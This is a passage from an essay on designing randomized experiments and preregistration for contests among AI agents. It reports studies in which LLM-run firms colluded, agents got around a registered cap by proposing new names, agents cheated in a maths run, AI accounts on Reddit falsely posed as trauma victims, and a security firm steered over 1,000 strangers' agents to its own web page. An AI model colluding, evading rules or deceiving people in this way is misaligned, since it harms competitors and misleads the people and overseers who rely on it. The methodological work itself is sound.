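| Reporting channel | Agents can report violations to staff who reply | No such channel | Rivals may file false reports |

If the intervention is announced monitoring, staff should check messages equally carefully in all the heats, or they will find more violations wherever they look harder. Similarly, a new reporting channel will produce more reports even if conduct improves, so the raters' coding should be used to measure conduct. The organizer can also test two changes at once by giving a quarter of the heats neither change, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter both. If the changes don't interact, the effect of each can be estimated using all the heats.

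Written bans have had mixed results in sandboxed tests. The strictest prompt in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests greatly reduced cheating. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a ban had much less effect in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. The firms could avoid competing by dividing the products between them. The study compared markets with no rule, with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and with software that enforced the rules. The software issued warnings, fined firms 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them.

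| Version | Runs with severe collusion (of 90) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

If the runs were independent, the effect of the written ban would lie between about −20 and +9 points, so the study doesn't show that such bans are useless. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher on average with the ban. Enforcement had a much clearer effect. Because runs of the same models resemble each other, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also treated the six combinations of models as the units. All six colluded less under enforcement. If enforcement had no effect, all six would change in the same direction by chance one time in 32.

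The enforcement version also gave firms a notice every round about their status and how to recover it, so the fines, the notices or both could have caused the improvement. A contest could separate the two effects by giving a third group of heats the notices alone. The software also punished some of the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have improved their scores by coordinating in a way that neither the software nor the researchers measured.

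### Separating the model from the operator

A drop in vote trading after a rule change doesn't show why agents were trading votes. To investigate the cause, the organizer could run each operator's scaffold on two models, A and B, with either the operator's instructions or a plain description of the task. The possible explanations predict different rates of vote trading across these conditions.

| Explanation | Model A, operator's instructions | Model B, operator's instructions | Model A, plain task | Model B, plain task |
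|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators asked for it | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Model A tends to do it unasked | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Model A obeys such requests and B resists them | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The plain task is essential for distinguishing the second explanation from the third, because the two look identical when operators write the instructions. Both would be evidence about model A, but they call for different remedies. In BazaarBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fit the third explanation, with GPT-5.4 as model A.

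Karten and colleagues show that results can differ greatly between models even when the task and instructions stay the same. In their simulated market, five firms sold the same product for a year, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three randomly chosen firms. On average, 87% of firms went bankrupt when they ran on Gemini 3 Flash, 67% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bankruptcy isn't misconduct, though, and each figure comes from only three runs. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed on every model, even if all five were told to keep prices above cost. An organizer who tested the models only in that second market would have missed most of the difference between them.

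Operators who won't let anyone replace their instructions may still accept a test based on timing. The organizer could announce the rule for one group of heats a week before operators submit their final scaffolds, announce it for a second group only after the scaffolds are final, and not announce it for a third. Operators in the second group can't react, so any effect there must come from how the models respond to the rule. If the rate of vote trading is 30% with no rule, 25% with the late rule and 15% with the early one, the models' response accounts for 5 percentage points of the drop and the operators' changes for the other 10.

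### Measuring collusion

Counting offers to trade votes is fairly easy because agents have to write them down. Collusion is harder to measure when agents never discuss it. In a heat of 20 where each agent votes for five other projects at random, about 13 pairs of agents will vote for each other by chance:

190 possible pairs × (5/19)² ≈ 13.2

Mutual votes alone therefore don't prove collusion. Popular projects would lead to even more of them, since two agents with good projects are likely to vote for each other honestly. Comparing the number of mutual votes in heats with and without the rule cancels out, on average, those that would occur without collusion.

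Tran and Yu argue that high prices or profits, from which researchers often infer collusion, can't show whether a cartel exists, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Their test copies a simulated market in progress, forces one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and then compares the rival's prices in the copy and the original. For example, if both firms are charging 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63, a rival that then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original has matched the cut in full.

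Tran and Yu trained small models against different opponents and then paired each with a copy of itself. One pair had trained against an opponent that copied its last price, and another against one that often undercut it. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their prices alone would not have distinguished them. In the first pair, neither firm reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the rival matched the cut, and the firm that made it lost money. Only the second pair enforced its high prices, and that result appeared in only four of nine training runs.

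Prices that move together don't necessarily show retaliation, because a firm that cares only about its current profit will still match about 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. Researchers also can't rely on what agents write to identify retaliation. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and other models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

By this standard, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues showed that penalties changed how firms divided the market, but did not show whether any firm had been enforcing the division. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since breaking up a cartel won't lower prices that are high because the agents misread the market.

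Nobody can copy a live market, so Tran and Yu suggest testing the agents in a sandboxed replica or comparing forced price cuts across matched markets, which gives less precise answers. In a contest, the organizer could place a reference agent in a random half of the heats, have it undercut the prevailing price for one round, and compare its rivals' next prices with those in the other heats. To test vote trading, the reference agent could accept a deal, receive a vote and fail to return it. If its partner then warned the others or refused to deal with it again, the agents would be enforcing their agreements. If nobody reacted, the agents might still be trading votes against the rules, but the practice would probably be easier to stop.

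### A small experiment on Moltbook

No one appears to have published a randomized trial like this among agents from many operators. Failure-First, a research program on how AI systems fail, did try a small intervention on Moltbook in February 2026, publishing nine posts about AI safety in six of the site's communities over two weeks. The researchers wanted to see whether agents would engage with the subject and whether an invented term, "decorative constraints," would spread.

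The posts received no upvotes and 20 comments, of which the researchers classed 18 as automated spam. Only one commenter used the term. That agent wrote several paragraphs that cited outside research and proposed a test of the idea. Failure-First concludes that the site rewards volume over quality, partly because the spam accounts had high karma (the site's reputation score) and the most thoughtful commenter had very little.

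The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show that the subject or the term made any difference. Upvotes on Moltbook went overwhelmingly to a few posts, and nine ordinary posts from a new account might also have received none. The sample is also too small to rule out moderate interest. Even if 28% of such posts normally got an upvote, all nine would get none about 5% of the time. The pattern in karma comes from the six accounts that happened to comment. Failure-First acknowledges that the sample was small and that it couldn't tell whether the spammers were independent agents or bots run by people.

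A randomized version would randomly assign each argument to be published with or without the invented term, then count the genuine comments. It would need far more posts than the original nine, which drew two genuine comments, or about 0.22 per post. If such comments arrived independently, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 106 posts in each group.

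## What to fix in advance and what participants are owed

A contest's log lets the organizer count almost anything, including vote trades, self-votes, insults, late replies and agents that quit. Suppose the organizer of the vote-trading trial compares the heats with and without the rule on 20 outcomes, and the rule affects none of them. Each comparison still has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

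1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The organizer could then announce that a ban on vote trading makes agents more polite, and readers would not know about the other 19 comparisons.

Outcomes in a real log overlap, which usually makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than 64%. But analysts also divide the data into groups, and 20 outcomes for each of four models at three prize levels make 240 comparisons. If nothing has any effect, about 12 of them will look significant on average, whether or not the outcomes overlap.

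The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 outcomes has to reach p < 0.0025. With that stricter threshold, the organizer would need about 33 heats per arm instead of 18 to detect the same fall in vote trading, from 30% to 15%. Naming one primary outcome in advance avoids the need for the extra heats.

Checking a single outcome repeatedly also produces false findings. An organizer who tests the results after each of 20 equal batches of data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 25% chance of a false positive. Barton and colleagues would have announced a strong result if they had stopped when one of their p-values was 0.0067, but they report that it then rose to 0.19 and fell to 0.0277.

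### Choices that change the answer

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much a researcher's choices can change a result. It tests whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. Nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people typically show, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

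The same paper answers an objection from John Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It replies that a low price makes it easier to keep trying until something works. The objection is even weaker for a live contest, because a skeptic can't repeat it for a dollar to check the result.

A researcher can also explore first and then register only the version that worked. In the paper's template, researchers therefore report the history of the pilot, including how many prompts and models they tried. A contest organizer should likewise report how many wordings of the rule they tested before choosing one.

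### What the plan has to settle

For the vote-trading trial, the main decisions could look like this.

| Decision | What the plan could say |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The rule lowers the share of agents that trade votes |
| Primary outcome | The share of agents that offer, request or accept a trade before voting closes. All other outcomes are exploratory |
| Exclusions | Count every agent that entered, including those that quit. Drop a heat only if the server fails before voting opens |
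| Suspected humans | Keep them in the main analysis, then repeat it without accounts flagged before the rule took effect |
| Stopping | Continue until voting closes, unless an outside monitor stops the trial because of harm |
| Model updates | Keep all heats in the comparison, record the time of the update, and also report results before and after it |

Exclusions need a rule fixed in advance because they can easily create a result. Suppose 108 of 360 agents (30%) trade votes without the contest rule being tested, and 90 of 360 (25%) do so with it. If the organizer then removes 20 of the traders in the second group because they "look human", the second rate falls to 70 of 340 (20.6%), and the apparent effect nearly doubles, from 5 to 9.4 percentage points. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between people's personal agents, discloses that an exclusion rule once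 reversed a pilot's conclusion in favor of the design under test. It reports its main results both with and without the exclusions.

The organizer should also flag suspected humans before the rule takes effect, for example in a qualifying round. A rule against vote trading may stop some agents from posting bursts of offers, which would make their timing look more regular. If the organizer flagged accounts by their timing during the trial, it would remove different kinds of accounts from the two groups.

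Changes during the run are likely. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to Moltbook's instruction files in about five weeks. One, on February 5, shortened the usual interval between an agent's visits from four hours to 30 minutes. This happened in the middle of the period that Li studied with a timing test based on the four-hour interval.

If the heats with and without the rule run at the same time, a model update affects both groups equally and the comparison stays fair, although the result describes a mixture of the old and new models. If the heats with the rule run first, the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

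*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a method in which researchers register the whole procedure, along with criteria for eligible models, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterward. They can't tune a prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. In the paper's own preregistered test, six of the seven setups that had produced a false result on the previous model did not do so on the next one. An organizer could apply this method to reference agents by registering the scaffold now and running it on a later model.

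### How preregistered studies of agents have fared

Several studies from 2026, mostly in closed environments, show what happens to such plans in practice. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) fixed five analyses in advance. The primary one tested whether the effect of enforcing roles in a team of agents on accuracy varied by model. After correction for multiple comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.17. Only one of the comparisons had enough data to detect a plausible difference, so the null result is only weak evidence that the models respond alike.

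*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested two predictions about small simulated economies run by copies of Claude Opus 4.8. The plan allowed three verdicts: pass, fail and "cannot answer." The first prediction, that differences in agents' earnings would match differences in their information, held within the registered margin. The second applied only if the agents' goals stayed spread out, but they converged in all 72 runs, so the verdict was "cannot answer." A contest needs this option too, because a trial of a rule against vote trading provides little evidence about the rule if almost nobody tries to trade.

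Agents can also defeat an intervention before the main run. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents choose which experiments to run, registered a cap on repeated orders. In trial runs the agents got around the cap by proposing new names, so the researchers withdrew it and kept a dated record of the change.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested whether a file of written rules restrains coding agents, lists 19 departures from its plan. Most changed nothing important, but one error prevented the study from answering its main question. In one comparison, the secondary method gave a significant result and the primary method did not. The plan had named the primary method, so the author reported the comparison as inconclusive. Without the plan, the author could have chosen either method and defended the choice.

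### One laboratory's retractions

One example comes from DX Research Group, which ran the two fleets of trading agents and grades its claims from live data. Barton and colleagues call a claim *firm* if it comes from a registered analysis of the full period, its margin of error accounts for positions that share a market day, and it passes at least one further check. *Provisional* claims are narrower or depend on a choice the laboratory couldn't fully test. The laboratory reports weak and retracted claims only to document what went wrong.

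The laboratory has retracted three results. An apparent trading advantage in one class of contracts was an artifact of the timestamps. The other two results were claims that one particular strategy or edition was the only one that made money. Both failed when the laboratory checked which days each group had traded, since a group that trades only while prices are rising can look skilled even if it trades no better than the rest. The laboratory withdrew both claims because it had compared eight strategies, six prompt templates and nine cohorts, with market days as the unit of analysis, and found none clearly profitable.

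The laboratory also compared agents with identical prompts, and their results still differed by about $3,500. A new prompt that appears to earn $2,000 more may therefore be no better. A contest organizer can estimate this variation by running two sets of pilot heats under the same rules.

A firm label doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right. The finding that agent identity explains 60% of the variation in leverage is firm by the laboratory's criteria, but it doesn't show that settings matter more than strategy text. The date of registration also matters. On July 25 and 26, the laboratory registered a test of whether a small language model could predict liquidations from what the trading agent had seen, but the positions it analyzed ran only to July 24. The registration still limited the laboratory's choice of methods, but it came too late to be a prediction about unseen data. Barton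 and colleagues classify the small improvement they found as provisional.

### Sealing the plan

Publishing a plan early can cause more trouble in an agent contest than in most fields, where the subjects won't read it. Operators can read how the organizer defines a vote trade and word their agents' offers to fall just outside the definition. Agents with web access can find the plan, much as one of Cesarano and colleagues' agents found the draft of their paper. A later model may also have the plan in its training data, as Claude Fable 5.2 evidently had the paper about Vending-Bench.

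An organizer can deal with this by sealing the plan with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same string. The organizer publishes the string at the start and the file at the end, so anyone can recompute the hash and check that the two match. Even a small edit made for a good reason breaks the match. Reviewers of *ContextEcho* (2026) received 15 registration documents, and the six with the author's name removed no longer matched their published hashes.

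A seal keeps the organizer from quietly rewriting the hypotheses, but it leaves several other problems.

A hash of the plan doesn't show when the organizer wrote it. The registrations for *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, were private files with hashes, and the record of one main run entered the repository together with its results. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that only its authors' private repository records when they froze their plan. An organizer should therefore post the hash where an outsider will date it, such as a public registry.

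An organizer could also seal 20 plans, each predicting a change in a different outcome, and open only one that came true. If the outcomes are independent, nothing has an effect, and each outcome is tested at the 5% significance level, at least one prediction will appear to come true 64% of the time. The organizer might never release an unfavorable plan. The organizer can prevent both problems by giving a registry or another outsider the full text of every plan, with instructions to release them all on a fixed date.

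If the organizer seals only the list of heats that will get the rule, an operator could work out the list by hashing every possibility. There are about 9.1 billion ways to choose 18 heats out of 36, and a single graphics card can hash them all within seconds. The organizer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, which makes this search impossible in practice.

Sealing the plan doesn't hide the intervention from the agents that receive it. It also protects the measures for only one season, because next year's operators and models can read the plan once the organizer releases it. The organizer can change the details each season, but that makes seasons somewhat harder to compare.

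### Consent when part of the plan is secret

People can't agree to something they know nothing about, so the organizer has to divide the plan into a public part and a sealed part. In the public part, the organizer should tell operators that the contest is also a study, that the rules may differ between heats, what data will be kept, and how much money they could lose. The sealed part can contain the hypotheses, the exact definitions and the list of heats. Disclosing the study gives up the main advantage of a natural field experiment, in which participants don't know they are being studied, but operators who know only that the rules may vary still can't prepare for a specific change.

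Consent should come from the operator, because an agent that accepts a website's terms may never mention them to the person whose money it is spending. In contests such as Colosseum's, a human must claim the agent before it can submit a project, and the organizer can ask for consent at that step.

The best-known case of an AI field experiment without consent took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes 1,532 comments that researchers at the University of Zurich posted from 33 AI-run accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor,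 among others. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify it.

Ethics review did not prevent this. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that its ethics committee had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to replies tailored to each user's guessed age, race, gender and politics without asking the committee again. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee told SWI swissinfo.ch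 that it would coordinate with online communities before such experiments in future.

The researchers' argument from necessity is weaker than it looks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information, but weren't told when or from whom. A monitoring system alerted the study team to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could step in. Anthropic waited until the end to reveal which of Project Deal's markets was real, but participants knew that agents would be trading for them. People who consent may differ from those who don't, so these studies lose some realism.

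Individual consent would not have settled every ethical question about the Reddit study. In a Bluesky post quoted by Retraction Watch, Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert asked whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias call the study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but, as the title indicates, they defend experiments that communities know about. Matias relied on help from the moderators of Reddit's science forum for his own trial of posted rules there.

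### Other people's agents

Experimenting on an agent also affects the person who runs it. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how a security company got more than 1,000 of other people's agents to visit a web page it controlled. The page was harmless, and the company wanted to show that an attacker could have asked for something worse. It recorded the visitors' internet addresses and published a map of their approximate locations. Its account does not mention asking the owners for permission.

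Owners benefit from learning that their agents are easy to manipulate, and a criminal would not have asked permission. But the owners paid for whatever computing the visits used, and the company collected data about where their machines were. It had already tested its own agents in a closed setting, so the live test mainly added evidence of scale. Other agents also began republishing versions of the company's posts, so the company could no longer fully end the test by stopping its own activity. Wilson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying thirteen agents they ran themselves, although strangers' agents still read and answered those agents' posts.

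### Losses and the power to stop

Operators can lose real money even without an experiment. Only 16.2% of the vaults in DX Terminal Pro finished with a profit. An organizer who randomly assigns a costly rule is responsible for the additional losses it causes. If agents under the rule earn $12 less on average than agents without it, the organizer can pay each affected operator $12 after the contest.

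A loss limit has to apply to the whole account. A cap of $100 per trade doesn't protect an operator whose agent buys and sells the same $100 position 50 times at a 2.3% fee per trade, because the fees come to about $230. Software outside the model could end trading once the account falls below, say, 80% of the deposit. The plan must then include a rule for counting agents that reach this limit, since they have less time to misbehave.

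Someone outside the research team, with access to the live logs and no stake in the result, should be able to stop the contest. In DeepMind's mathematics run, agents reported the cheating through a channel that nobody was monitoring. The plan can name triggers for stopping, such as a threat against a person, a leak of private data or a loss to anyone who didn't enter. Stopping a trial as soon as the harm looks large tends to make the harm look larger than it is, because the stop is more likely to come when chance has pushed the measured harm above its true level. Researchers should therefore report that the contest was stopped early, but avoiding this bias doesn't justify letting the harm continue.

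### The organizer's interest and the logs

Organizers usually gain from a particular kind of result. Circle wanted agents to use its currency, DX Research Group builds scaffolds, and Anthropic sells the models whose bargaining it studied. A security company attracts attention by finding something alarming. Each organizer also decided what to publish, though none of this shows that their results are wrong.

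If 20 organizers each test the same useless warning, on average one of them will get a significant result at the 5% level. If only that organizer publishes, readers will conclude that warnings work. Committing before the contest to release the results, whatever they show, addresses this problem better than disclosing interests. An outside analyst can run the registered analysis, and the companies whose models took part can check the facts without having a veto. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* was sent to the makers of the agents, along with the transcripts, before the preprint was posted.

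The released logs should cover every heat, including failed attempts, and must identify the condition and model behind each message. The public archive of the Zurich comments lacks these labels, so Jaidka and Ahmed could study the comments only as a mixture of several models' output.

Privacy limits what an organizer can release. DX Research Group keeps its successor fleet's raw records private because they contain user identifiers. More than a third of the Moltbook agents that Luo and colleagues studied had disclosed sensitive facts about their owners. An organizer can publish a redacted log, let outside researchers examine the original under a confidentiality agreement, and post the hashes of both versions when the contest ends. Those researchers can then confirm that the original is complete and that the redactions removed only personal details.
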